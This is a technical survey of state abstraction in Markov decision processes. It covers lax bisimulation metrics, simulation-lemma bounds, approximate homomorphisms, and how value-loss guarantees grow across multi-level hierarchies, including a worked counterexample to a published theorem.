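Ferns and colleagues compare "east" only with "east", so their metric puts the two mirror-image cells in the charger room some distance apart. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), allow any action to match any other. Let δ((s, a), (t, b)) be the weighted reward difference plus the weighted moving cost when the robot takes a in s and b in t. Their lax bisimulation metric is

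d(s, t) = max { max over a of min over b of δ, max over b of min over a of δ }.

For each action in s, we find the distance to the closest action in t, and take the largest of these distances. We then do the same starting from t and keep the larger of the two results. The mirror-image cells are now at distance zero, because "east" in one matches "north" in the other. In general, two states are at distance zero exactly when some MDP homomorphism maps them to the same abstract state.

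The lax distance is never larger than the original distance, since an action in one state can always be matched with the same action in the other. Taylor and colleagues prove that it still bounds the difference between the two states' optimal values, so its bound is at least as tight as the original one.

Their test case was a cross of 25 states, with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8. The natural simplification groups cells by their distance from the centre, which gives seven classes. As the tolerance rose, the lax metric quickly reduced the model to six or seven classes. The original metric cannot easily produce this grouping, and it tends to merge neighbouring cells first, even though they can behave quite differently. Taylor and colleagues' guarantee for merged states is twice as loose as the original one, 4ε/(c_R(1 − γ)), so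 they gave the lax metric half the tolerance to keep the comparison fair.

Distances still add when actions are renamed. Tao and colleagues use the same kind of matching between models, even models with different sets of actions. Their conference version, *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), compared only actions with the same name and gave looser bounds.

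Designers sometimes restrict which actions may match, for example by not letting a movement match a delivery. In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) show that distances still add if the rules allow a to match c whenever they allow a to match b and b to match c. A designer who writes separate matching rules for each link could easily break this condition without noticing.

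### Pessimism about actions

Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, an action that no sensible policy would take can determine the distance. Suppose two absorbing states both give a reward of 1 for working, while idling gives 0 in the first and 0.9 in the second. With γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10, because the robot should always work. But the metric bounds the difference in their values only by 9, entirely because of idling. The lax metric gives the same bound, since the closest match for idling in the first state is idling in the second.

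Zurek and colleagues explain both metrics as a game between two players. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and a plan for pairing up the next states. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play moves to the next pair. The distance between the two original states is the total the challenger collects, discounted by γ, when both play optimally. The challenger is trying to find differences, so it has no reason to avoid bad actions.

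One response is to hold the policy fixed. Pablo Samuel Castro's π-bisimulation metric of 2020 compares only the rewards and transitions that a given policy π produces. If π always works, the two states in the example are at distance zero. Tao and colleagues extend this metric to pairs of models, where it bounds the difference in the value of π and still obeys the triangle inequality. For a stack, this is useful for checking a policy that has already been chosen. The guarantee covers only that policy, so it does not protect a planner that uses the top model to search for a better one.

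Zurek and colleagues' milder remedy is to make the challenger stay with one of the two states throughout. The resulting distance depends on the direction of the comparison and gives one-sided bounds. In the example, the second state can be worth at most 1 more than the first, since idling there for a reward of 0.9 is close to working in the first for a reward of 1. The bound in the other direction is still 9.

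### The cost of computing the distance

Ferns and colleagues' method takes time that grows with at least the fourth power of the number of states. Pérez shows that the metric equals the value of a robust MDP, a decision process in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. Each state of this robust MDP is a pair of original states. The agent chooses actions to make the pair differ, and the opponent chooses the moving plan. Standard algorithms for robust MDPs therefore also compute the metric.

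On a 25-state grid, Pérez's method cut the time from 333 seconds to 15, and on a 100-state grid, from 88 minutes to under seven. On a 400-state grid, which has 160,000 pairs, it ran out of memory, while the old method had not finished after two hours. Zurek and colleagues likewise found that an algorithm for solving games converged much faster than plain repetition on ten random MDPs. Neither result makes the metric easy to compute for the ground model of the office building, which has 100 million pairs of cells.

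Researchers who work with large systems usually give up part of the definition. The MICo distance (Castro and colleagues, 2021) fixes the policy and does not search for the optimal transport plan. It draws the two next states independently, which makes it easy to estimate from samples but means that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to an absorbing state with reward 1 per step or to one with reward 0. Two independent draws disagree half the time, so with γ = 0.9 the state is 4.5 away from itself in units of value. Zurek and colleagues confirm that the triangle inequality still holds for this distance, so adding it up along a stack gives a valid bound. But for three perfect copies of a model stacked on one another, the bound would be 13.5, even though the true gap is zero and could never exceed 10.

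Computing the distance for only some of the states requires less computation. Tao and colleagues did this in the wireless test, keeping only states for which they had enough data.

The bounds also grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Zurek and colleagues define the metric for undiscounted problems as the value of the same game with γ = 1, and they give conditions under which it stays finite. For example, suppose that for any two states and any action, the two distributions over next states have at least probability α in common. Two copies of the process can then be made to meet with probability at least α at each step and move together afterwards. The distance is therefore at most the largest difference in reward divided by α, however long the process runs. This bound can help decide which states within one model to merge, but it does not apply to the distance between a model and its abstraction,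 because processes in two separate models never reach a common state.

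## What a single approximate abstraction costs in value

Bisimulation distances are slow to compute, so most guarantees for a single abstraction use errors that are easier to measure, such as one-step errors in rewards and transition probabilities, and multiply them by some power of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). Unless otherwise stated, the examples below use γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 100 and a bound of 100 or more is vacuous.

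### How one-step errors turn into a value gap

The horizon factors come from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the value of one fixed policy in two models with the same states and actions. Suppose the models' expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, and the absolute differences between their transition probabilities, summed over all next states, are at most ε_T. Let G be the largest difference between the policy's values in the two models, over all states.

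The gap in a given state has three parts. First, the immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. Second, the models send some probability to different next states. Since ε_T counts this misplaced probability twice, the true amount is at most ε_T/2. Ending up in the wrong state can cost at most the full range of values, 1/(1−γ), and the cost comes one step later, so this part is at most γ · ε_T/(2(1−γ)). Third, the models may disagree about the value of the next state even when they agree on which state it is. That disagreement is at most G, again one step later. Therefore

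G ≤ ε_R + γ · ε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γ · G,

and solving for G gives the lemma:

G ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ · ε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

Reward and transition errors can both recur at every step, which accounts for one factor of 1/(1−γ) in each term. The transition term has a second factor because a wrong transition can also affect the rewards that follow. With both errors at 0.01, the reward term contributes 1 and the transition term 49.5, for a bound of 50.5.

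Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma overcounts. It adds another ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, even when there is no correctly placed probability left to lose. With ε_T = 0.01, the total reaches 100% after 200 steps and keeps growing. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two models, which is the amount of probability that both place on the same states. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after 200 steps at least 37% remains. The overlapping part contributes at most ε_R per step to the gap, and the rest contributes at most 1. Adding this up over time gives

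G ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

With both errors at 0.01, this bound is 33.8.

The jamming lift shows that the new bound can be exact. A model that leaves out a one per cent chance of jamming has ε_T = 0.02 and ε_R = 0. The original lemma limits the gap between the predicted and true values to 99. The new bound limits it to 49.75, which is the actual gap when the predicted value is 100. Lobel and Parr use a pair of models of this kind to prove that no smaller bound can hold in general. The chance of jamming acts like a lower discount factor because it removes a fixed share of the expected future reward at each step.

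The new bound is much tighter than the original lemma only when the errors are large. The original lemma is the linear approximation to the new bound, so the two nearly coincide for small errors. To guarantee a value gap below 5, both one-step errors have to be about 0.001 under either bound.

### Approximate homomorphisms

The simulation lemma does not apply directly to an abstraction, because the abstract model has fewer states than the ground model. Ravindran and Barto adapt the argument to approximate homomorphisms. Like an exact homomorphism, an approximate one merges states and relabels actions, but its abstract rewards and transitions are weighted averages over the merged state-action pairs. In one example, they fold the four nearly symmetric quarters of a navigation task into one. A region open in only two of the quarters becomes one that the agent can enter with probability 1/2.

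Their bound uses three quantities. K_r is the largest difference between a ground reward and the matching abstract reward. K_p is the largest difference in transition probabilities, which we find by adding up the absolute differences over all classes. The third, δ, is the range of rewards in the abstract model. If the robot follows the policy that is optimal in the abstract model, its value loss is at most

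2/(1−γ) · [K_r + γ/(1−γ) · δ · K_p/2].

The proof repeats the three-part argument but compares ground values with abstract ones. An abstract value is the same for every state in a class, so only the total probability of reaching each class matters. The abstract values span at most δ/(1−γ), so a wrong turn can lower the value by at most that much. This limits the gap between ground and abstract values to half of the expression above. The true optimal value and the value of the robot's actual policy each lie within that gap of the abstract prediction, so they differ by at most twice the gap. Ravindran and Barto take both steps from Whitt's 1978 work.

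With K_r = K_p = 0.01 and δ = 1, the bound is 101, which is vacuous because it exceeds the largest possible value. The transitions account for 99 of that. Lobel and Parr's argument also works for merged states if we measure the overlap between classes instead of individual states. This reduces the bound to 67.6, which still allows the robot to lose two thirds of the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound on the value gap is the smallest possible, but their proof does not settle whether the doubled bound on value loss can be reduced.

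The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. In the ten-cell corridor, K_r is 0.9, K_p is 1.8 and δ is 0.1, so the bound is 1,962, but the robot can earn at most 1 and its actual loss is zero. Ravindran and Barto explain that this happens because a policy depends only on which action ranks highest in each state, so large errors do no harm if the best action still ranks highest. They call for bounds that better reflect how well the resulting policy performs. They also note that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two MDPs, so the term means little without the values of K_r and K_p.

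K_p treats all classes as equally different, whereas the lax metric of Taylor and colleagues accounts for the distance between destinations.

### Merging states with similar optimal values

Another approach compares values directly, without requiring similar rewards or transitions. For example, *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls two Markov chains homomorphic if their value functions are linearly related, and uses this definition to look for abstractions whose optimal policy is also optimal in the ground model.

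Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work with optimal action values. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. They merge states only if, for every action, the optimal action values differ by at most ε. The value loss is then at most

2ε/(1−γ)².

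The proof has three steps. Averaging over a class changes each action value by at most ε, and this error can recur at every step of the abstract process, so the abstract action values are within ε/(1−γ) of the true ones. One action's value may be too high by that much and another's too low, so a single choice loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The robot makes such a choice at every step, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ)².

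With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε, or 200 for ε = 0.01. It becomes vacuous once ε reaches 0.005.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman tested this kind of merging on five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the largest possible value is 20 and the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 0.025. They solved each problem exactly, merged states greedily in random order, and measured how well the abstract policy performed in the ground model. Merging caused no loss of value in a ten-state chain and very little in a grid with hidden mines. In a random process with 100 states, value fell smoothly as ε rose, because many of the policies are nearly as good as the best one.

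A taxi problem behaved differently. Some merging lost no value up to about ε = 0.025, but beyond that the value fell sharply, at an ε that was harmless in the other problem. The taxi earns nothing until it has delivered its passengers, so an abstraction that loses one essential distinction can lose the whole reward. The drop starts where the bound becomes vacuous, which is probably a coincidence, but it still shows why a designer can't assume the real loss will always be far below the bound.

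This method needs the optimal action values before any merging, so the designer has to solve the problem that the abstraction was supposed to simplify. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman therefore also consider merging states with similar models. Here two states may share a class if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most ε and so do their probabilities of reaching each class. For a ground model with N states, their bound on the value loss is

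2ε · [1 + γ(N−1)]/(1−γ)³.

For the office building, with 10,000 cells and ε = 0.01, this comes to 198 million.

The proof of this bound also contains a mistake. It assumes that moving to one member of a class is as good as moving to another. Suppose two lifts each earn 1 per step, and one jams permanently with probability 0.001 per step while the other never jams. Their working states satisfy the condition with ε = 0.001. An intermediate step of the proof implies that the optimal values of these states differ by at most 0.3, but they differ by 9. The final bound is still correct because it follows from the homomorphism bound. Under the same condition, K_r is at most ε and K_p is at most ε times the number of classes. For 100 rooms, the homomorphism bound is then about 9,900, which is also vacuous but 20,000 times smaller.

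### What weighting by visits gains

The guarantees so far for merged states hold for any averaging weights, which makes them weak. Van Roy works out how much the right weights can improve them. In his setting, the robot stores a single value for each class and chooses actions by looking one step ahead in the ground model. The smallest error that any such set of stored values could have, e, is half the largest spread of optimal values within a class.

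With fixed weights, the stored values are within 2e/(1−γ) of the optimal ones. Looking one step ahead can multiply this error by up to 2γ/(1−γ), as it did in the charging bay, so the value loss is at most

4γe/(1−γ)².

If the optimal values within each class differ by at most ε, then e is at most ε/2 and the bound is 2γε/(1−γ)². This is almost identical to the bound for merging states with similar action values. Van Roy proves that no smaller bound holds in general when all states are weighted equally. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 396.

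Now suppose that each state's weight is the share of time that the robot's final policy spends there. The average loss over the states the robot visits is then at most

2γe/(1−γ),

or 1.98 for the same e. The weights remove a factor of 2/(1−γ), which is 200 here.

The improvement comes from errors cancelling out. If each state's weight matches how often the robot visits it, replacing values by class averages leaves the overall average unchanged. Van Roy uses this to show that the average stored value, taken over the states the robot visits, equals the average value the policy earns. Overestimates in some states exactly offset underestimates in others, so the errors no longer build up from one step to the next. The only remaining loss comes from the stored values' distance from the optimum, which contributes the single factor of 1/(1−γ).

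This guarantee covers the average over visited states, while the earlier one covers the worst state. Van Roy shows that the difference matters less as γ approaches 1, provided the robot can reach every state from every other.

Because the weights and the policy depend on each other, there may be no consistent solution. If the robot sometimes picks actions at random, a solution always exists, but the randomness adds a small loss. Van Roy points out in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* that temporal-difference learning, a standard method, uses such weights automatically. After each move, it adjusts the stored value of the class the robot has just left, using the reward and the stored value of the class the robot has entered. States that the robot visits often therefore have the most influence. If the method converges, the better bound applies.

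This circularity is awkward for a stack because the designer has to choose the weights for the lowest link first, but the robot's visits depend on the policy that comes from the top.

### Abstract actions that take many steps

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) compares whole visits to a room rather than single steps, because an abstract action such as "leave through the east door" may take five steps or fifty. For each room and abstract action, the abstract model predicts the discounted reward that the robot will collect before it leaves, and the discounted probability that it will leave into each other room. An exit after k steps is weighted by γ^k, so slower exits count for less.

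An abstraction is (α, β)-realizable if, for each of its actions, some option meets two conditions from every cell where the robot might enter the room:

- The reward falls short of the prediction by at most α/(1−γ).
- For each other room, the discounted probability of leaving into it falls short of the prediction by at most β/(1−γ).

Theorem 1 of the paper then limits how far a policy made of these options can fall short of the value that the abstract model predicts for it. With M rooms and an abstract discount factor of γ′, the shortfall is at most

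α/(1−γ)² + β · M/((1−γ)²(1−γ′)).

The proof adds up the errors visit by visit. Each visit can fall short by α/(1−γ) in reward. A visit takes at least one step, so each later error is discounted by at least one more factor of γ, and summing over all visits gives the other factor of 1/(1−γ). An error in the exits can reduce the robot's value by as much as the whole future value of a room, which is at most 1/(1−γ′).

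For α = 0.01 and β = 0, the bound is 100, which is vacuous. However, this α is very loose, because it allows a shortfall of 1 on every visit. Cipollone and colleagues say that α and β should scale with 1 − γ. With α = 0.0001, the robot can lose 0.01 per visit and the bound is 1, which matches the simulation lemma's bound for a reward error of 0.01 per step. Setting β to 0.01 would impose no condition, because it would allow a probability to be wrong by 1.

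Realizability limits only overprediction. A floor plan that leaves out a door can satisfy it perfectly, because the robot can do everything the plan predicts. But the robot might still take a longer route than it would if the plan showed the door. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the abstraction to be optimistic, or "admissible" in their terms. For every option in the ground model, there must be an abstract action whose predictions for the reward and for each exit are at least as high. The best abstract value is then at least as high as the true optimal value. The robot's policy falls short of the abstract value by no more than the bound in Theorem 1, so its value loss is also within that bound, rather than the usual twice the bound.

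Optimism and realizability conflict, which limits which cells can form a room. In an example from the paper with γ = 0.95, an exit is 11 steps from one entry cell and 21 steps from another, so the discounted exit probabilities are 0.57 and 0.34. An optimistic model has to predict at least 0.57, which is 0.23 too high for a robot starting from the farther cell. Cipollone and colleagues reduce this problem by letting predictions depend on which room the robot came from, but that helps only if the robot reaches the two entry cells from different rooms.

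Long abstract actions should also shorten the horizon, since the robot makes fewer decisions. Cipollone and colleagues show that an optimistic model can use a discount factor γ′ lower than the ground model's γ only if every room takes several steps to cross and rewards are sparse. If the robot can cross even one room in a single step, γ′ has to equal γ.

Lobel and Parr extend their overlap argument to options as well. Suppose a designer has a set of options that can produce an optimal policy and replaces each one with an approximate version. The discounted reward of each option changes by at most ε_R, and its discounted probability of ending in any particular cell changes by at most ε_T. In 2020, Abel and colleagues had bounded the resulting loss by (ε_R + N · ε_T)/(1−γ)², where N is the number of cells. Lobel and Parr reduce this to

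1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ + (N−1) · ε_T).

With 10,000 cells, exact rewards and an ε_T of one millionth, the older bound is 100 and the newer one is 50. ε_T has to be this small because it applies to each cell separately, and 10,000 differences of one millionth can add up to one per cent.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table applies the main bounds with γ = 0.99. Where a bound involves both reward and transition errors, the two errors are the same size.

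| What has to be small | Bound on value loss for an error of 0.01 | Error that guarantees a loss of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step rewards and class transitions, approximate homomorphism | 101 | 0.001 |
| The same errors, using the overlap argument | 67.6 | 0.001 |
| Differences in optimal action values within a class | 200 | 0.0005 |
| Error of the best single value per class, equal weights | 396 | 0.00025 |
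| The same error, weighted by visits (average loss only) | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| Reward shortfall α in an optimistic abstraction, with β = 0 | 100 | 0.001 |

The rows measure different things, so a smaller number does not necessarily mean a better abstraction. An error of 0.01 in an action value is one ten-thousandth of the largest possible value, but errors of 0.01 in the one-step rewards and probabilities can change a value by 33.8. Therefore, the bound of 200 in the third row comes from a far stricter condition than the bound of 101 in the first.

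One-step errors are the easiest of these to measure, but measuring them accurately enough takes a lot of data. To guarantee that the robot loses no more than a tenth of the largest possible value, the one-step errors must be about 0.001. Estimating a single probability near one half with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 250,000 observations.

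## How value loss grows in a hierarchy of many levels

*Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) extends guarantees for a single link between levels to hierarchies in which both states and actions become more abstract at every level. Its theorem gives a bound on value loss that grows in proportion to the number of levels, but the written proof covers only two levels. With three or more, the theorem's assumptions allow a larger loss than its bound, although a small change to one assumption makes the growth linear again.

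### Options tied to an abstract state

An ordinary option may start in one room and end in another. When the robot enters a given cell, it may therefore be partway through one of several options or about to choose a new one. Its expected reward can differ in each case, so a high-level policy has no single value in that cell.

Abel and colleagues avoid this problem with φ-relative options. Such an option can start in any cell of one abstract state and ends as soon as the robot leaves that abstract state. For example, "head for the east door" could be an option for one room, and it would end when the robot left by any door. Every abstract state must have at least one option. A deterministic high-level policy then fixes what the robot does in each cell, so the policy has an ordinary value function.

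The value loss of a map φ with a set of options O is the loss of the best policy they can express:

L(φ, O) = min over π of max over s of [V*(s) − V^π(s)],

where π ranges over the ground policies that correspond to high-level ones.

For a single link, the loss is bounded if every room has one good option. Suppose the robot, starting from any cell in the room, loses at most ε by following this option until it leaves and acting optimally afterwards. If it uses such an option in every room, it can lose up to ε in each room it visits. Each loss comes at least one step after the previous one, so the discounted total is at most ε/(1−γ).

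Abel and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the value loss is at most η, then every cell must have an option that loses at most η in this sense. So if every option in even one room loses more than η, the value loss for the whole building must also exceed η.

### What the theorem assumes

A hierarchy of depth n repeats this construction n times, starting from the ground model at level 0. Each level's model averages the results of whole options over the states merged at that level.

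Let V_i(π) be the value that the model at level i predicts for a policy π, so that V_0(π) is the true value. A policy from a high level translates into a policy at every lower level, so the lower models can evaluate it too. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Neighbouring levels agree on values.** For every policy π that level i can express, |V_{i−1}(π) − V_i(π)| ≤ κ in every state.
- **Each level keeps a good policy.** Let π_i be the policy with the smallest true loss among those that level i can express. Level i + 1 can then express a policy π′ with |V_i(π_i) − V_i(π′)| ≤ ℓ in every state.

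The first link must also have a value loss of at most ℓ.

The condition on κ is strict. All the cells in a room share one predicted value, so their true values can differ by at most 2κ under any policy the level can express. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a delivery and γ = 0.99. Cells 10 and 30 steps from the delivery point are worth 0.90 and 0.74, so κ must be at least 0.08 for a room that contains both. For a floor that merges rooms 10 and 110 steps away, κ must be at least 0.29. Since higher levels merge states that are further apart, κ will often be largest near the top.

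Abel and colleagues strongly suspect that suitable abstractions satisfy both assumptions, but do not prove it. As evidence for the first, they cite the earlier result on merging states with similar optimal action values. That result covers only optimal values, but κ must cover every policy the level can express.

*Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions* (Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues) gives a bound for one link that covers every policy. The bound has the same form as the simulation lemma but is about twice as large. It gives a κ of 10 when γ = 0.99, values are at most 100, and the one-step errors in rewards and transitions are both 0.001.

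### The proof for two levels

The theorem states that the best policy at the top of the hierarchy has a true loss of at most

n(κ + ℓ).

For two levels, the proof moves from the optimal value to the true value of a level-2 policy in four steps:

1. Level 1 can express a policy π₁ whose true value is within ℓ of the optimum.
2. Level 1 predicts a value for π₁ that is within κ of its true value.
3. Level 2 can express a policy π₂ whose value, as predicted at level 1, is within ℓ of the value predicted there for π₁.
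4. The value that level 1 predicts for π₂ is within κ of its true value.

By the triangle inequality, the total is at most 2κ + 2ℓ.

The theorem also appears in Abel's doctoral thesis, with the same two-level proof. Both versions state that induction extends the argument to n levels. In a blog post also titled *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel (2020) explains that each level of the hierarchy adds one loss of each kind.

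### What a third level adds

Neither the paper nor the thesis writes out the induction, and carrying it out gives a different total. Let L(i) be a bound on the true loss of π_i, the best policy that level i can express. The second assumption compares π_i with a policy from level i + 1, but only through the values that level i predicts. We therefore have to get from the true value of π_i to its predicted value at level i. Since κ covers only neighbouring levels, this takes i steps of κ each. After the comparison, it takes another i steps to get from the predicted value of the new policy back to its true value. Therefore

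L(i+1) ≤ L(i) + ℓ + 2iκ.

Starting from L(1) ≤ ℓ and adding up the steps gives

L(n) ≤ nℓ + n(n−1)κ.

For two levels, the bound from the induction equals the published bound. Beyond two levels, its κ term grows with the square of the number of levels. With five levels and κ = ℓ = 0.1, the published bound is 1.0 and the induction gives 2.5.

If the links have different values of κ, the lowest ones matter most. The argument crosses link j twice for every level from j to n − 1, or 2(n − j) times in total. In a stack of five, the κ of the lowest link therefore counts eight times. The κ of the top link does not count because the argument never uses the top model's predictions, which is why the thesis assumes agreement only up to level n − 1.

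A small example shows that the loss can exceed the published bound, so no tighter induction could prove the theorem. Suppose a robot starts in cell a, b or c, takes one action, collects a reward and stops. The first link merges a and b into one room and gives b all the weight in the averages, while c forms a room of its own. The second link merges the two rooms into a floor and gives c's room all the weight. Abel and colleagues allow any weights that add up to 1. The third link merges nothing but keeps only one plan.

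| Plan | Reward from a | Reward from b | Reward from c | Highest level that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10.00 | 9.80 | 9.70 | Ground |
| A | 9.90 | 9.80 | 9.70 | 1 |
| B | 9.60 | 9.70 | 9.70 | 2 |
| C | 9.61 | 9.51 | 9.41 | 2 |
| D | 9.11 | 9.21 | 9.31 | 3 |

For a robot in cell a, the reward columns also show a plan's true value and the values predicted at levels 1 and 2, from left to right. In rows A to D, neighbouring columns differ by at most 0.1, so κ = 0.1.

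The other assumption holds with ℓ = 0.1. Plan A is within 0.1 of the optimum in every cell. Level 2 drops A but keeps B, and the level-1 predictions for these two plans differ by at most 0.1. At level 2, C has the smallest true loss, at most 0.39, compared with 0.40 for B. Level 3 keeps only D, and the level-2 predictions for C and D differ by 0.1.

Yet D loses 0.89 in cell a, which exceeds the published three-level bound of 0.6 but is within the 0.9 given by the induction. The loss is large because the level-2 model's value for C in that cell is 0.20 too low and its value for D is 0.20 too high, so a true difference of 0.50 appears to be only 0.10.

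### Two ways to restore linear growth

One remedy is to compare every level directly with the ground model. If each level's predictions are within κ of the true values, every new level needs only one step of κ up and one back down. Then L(i+1) ≤ L(i) + ℓ + 2κ, and the total is

nℓ + 2(n−1)κ.

This requires an end-to-end check at every level that informs the next one, which may be impossible if the ground model is too large to evaluate.

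The other remedy is to change which policy each level must preserve. Level i + 1 must now come within ℓ of the policy that the level-i model ranks highest, rather than the truly best policy at level i. Each link then lowers the highest predicted value by at most κ + ℓ, so after n − 1 links this value is at most (n−1)(κ+ℓ) below the true optimum. The last link loses at most another ℓ, and returning to the ground model adds at most (n−1)κ to the loss. The total loss is again at most nℓ + 2(n−1)κ, although this argument compares only neighbouring levels.

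The changed condition would have rejected the third link in the example. The level-2 model ranks B highest, at 9.70, and predicts only 9.31 for D, a shortfall of 0.39, not 0.1. The condition is also easier to check, because a designer can find the highest-ranked policy by solving the level's own model, whereas finding the truly best one requires the ground model.

With κ = ℓ = 0.1, the three totals are:

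| Levels | Published bound | Induction from the published assumptions | Either remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

Even a bound that grows linearly can allow the loss of most of the available value if κ comes from one-step errors. With κ = 10, as in the calculation based on Ahmetoglu and colleagues, five levels contribute 200 to the quadratic bound and 80 to the linear one, when no value exceeds 100. Reducing the linear contribution to 8 would require one-step errors of 0.0001.

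### The best policy at the top and the one a planner chooses

All these totals apply to the best policy that the top level can express. A planner at the top may not choose that policy, because it picks the one with the highest predicted value in the top model, and after n links those predictions may be off by nκ. Lobel and Parr show that planning in a single inaccurate model can lose up to twice the prediction error in value, so here the planner's choice can increase the loss by as much as 2nκ.

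For five levels with κ = ℓ = 0.1, this adds 1.0 to the 2.5 from the induction, so the planner's loss can be up to 3.5, compared with the 1.0 in the published theorem. Here κ must also cover the top link, because the planner relies on the top model's predictions.

Both remedies also reduce the planner's loss. If every level, including the top, is within κ of the ground model, choosing a policy by the top model adds only 2κ to the loss. If each level preserves the policy that the model below ranks highest, the top model's highest predicted value is at most n(κ+ℓ) below the optimum, and the true value of the chosen policy can be up to nκ lower still. Either way, the planner loses at most nℓ + 2nκ, which is 1.5 here.

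### Experiments with one link

Abel and colleagues ran their main experiment in a four-room grid, where a robot starts at the bottom left and has to reach a goal at the top right. Each room was one abstract state, so the hierarchy had a single link. They gave every room one nearly optimal option and up to four more that moved the robot at random until it left the room. A standard learning algorithm chose among the options after 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 interactions.

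With one option per room, the algorithm had a near-optimal policy immediately because it had nothing to choose between. As the researchers added random options, it found worse policies for the same amount of experience, though its results approached the optimum with more experience. The good option was still available, so the value loss as the theorem defines it stayed small even when the robot's actual loss grew. When all the options were random, the algorithm failed even with a million interactions.

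They also measured the best value that the options could express in five small problems. It fell from 0.86 to 0.85 in the four rooms and from 0.71 to 0.70 in a maze with lava, and did not change in a taxi problem. It fell by about 5% in a random decision process and by about 11%, from 0.74 to 0.66, in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

When the researchers moved the goals far from those they had used to build the options, the robot learned worse with the options than without them. The values of κ and ℓ depend on the rewards, so a stack that preserves value for one set of deliveries may not preserve it for another.

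### Planning with up to five levels

Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2008) tested deeper stacks in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*. They studied problems in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Their program builds a hierarchy that it can reuse for journeys to any goal location.

At each link, the program groups states in pairs and looks for options that lead from one pair to a neighbouring one. It accepts an option only if the expected cost and the probability of success are nearly the same from both starting states. Otherwise, it splits the pair. Small groups keep the error at each link low but reduce the number of states only slightly, so the program builds more levels to shrink the problem further.

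The program also treats every accepted option as certain to succeed, which makes planning much faster. But when it builds the next level, it checks success probabilities in a model where nothing ever fails, so the checks cannot detect the error that the link below introduced.

The researchers compared hierarchies of different depths on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, using 1,000 random pairs of starting points and goals. Each move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise went in one of the other three directions. Even with no merging, planning as if moves were certain took less than 1% of the time a leading exact solver needed, and the routes were only slightly worse. Adding levels, up to five, sped up planning further but made the routes worse.

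This supports the expectation that loss grows with depth but does not show whether the growth is linear or quadratic. Isaza and colleagues compared the best settings they found at each depth, so other settings could change along with the number of levels. Their theoretical bound covers one link, and they warn that good solutions may be hard to guarantee with many levels.

On a smaller grid, as moves became less reliable, routes became worse relative to the optimum, but the advantage in planning time grew. With typical settings, routes on an ordinary grid cost about 1.25 times the optimum and planning was about 30 times faster, while routes in a simulated river with a current cost about 1.4 times the optimum and planning was about 800 times faster. The researchers used only one level of abstraction for the maps from commercial video games.

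### Later results on deeper hierarchies

Most later guarantees still concern one link. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) gives an exact condition for simulating a set of options in an abstract model. The abstract state must contain enough information to predict where each option will lead and whether the robot can start it. The value of an abstract state then equals the average true value of the ground states it represents. This is weaker than having κ = 0, because individual ground states can still differ from the average. Cipollone and colleagues bound the loss of the policy the robot actually learns, but also for a single abstraction.

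*Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) describes a method that compresses a decision process repeatedly over many levels, with more complex actions at each coarser scale. Compressing the optimal values at one scale gives, in an appropriate sense, the optimal values at the next. κ measures this kind of agreement between neighbouring levels for every policy, whereas the paper's result is for optimal values.

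Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analyse hierarchies of any depth but study a different source of loss. A robot that commits to a subtask until it ends cannot switch when a slip or a blocked corridor makes another subtask better. Liu and Jing compare this commitment with choosing a subtask again at every step.

In an exact grid example where loss is measured in steps, a robot that trains to commit to its choices and then does so needs 12 steps on average. If it keeps the same policy but chooses again at every step, it needs 11. If it also trains for choosing at every step, it needs 8. Training for commitment therefore accounts for three of the four extra steps.

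With two levels, Liu and Jing prove that choosing again at every step is at least as good as committing to a subtask, provided the policy that selects the subtasks is optimal for the way it was originally used. With more levels, they also require every subtask available lower down to be available to the task at the top. In their counterexample, this condition fails and choosing again from above reduces the value. The lower tasks can have different rewards from the higher ones, so an interruption from above can break up a useful sequence.

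Abel and colleagues' options avoid this loss. If a deterministic policy chooses again while the robot is still in the same room, it picks the same option, so committing to the option doesn't change what the robot does.

Making fewer decisions can also reduce accumulated error. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) analyses methods that estimate values by passing information backwards from the end of a task. If each update adds an error of at most ε, D successive updates add at most Dε. An abstract action that covers many steps can reduce D.

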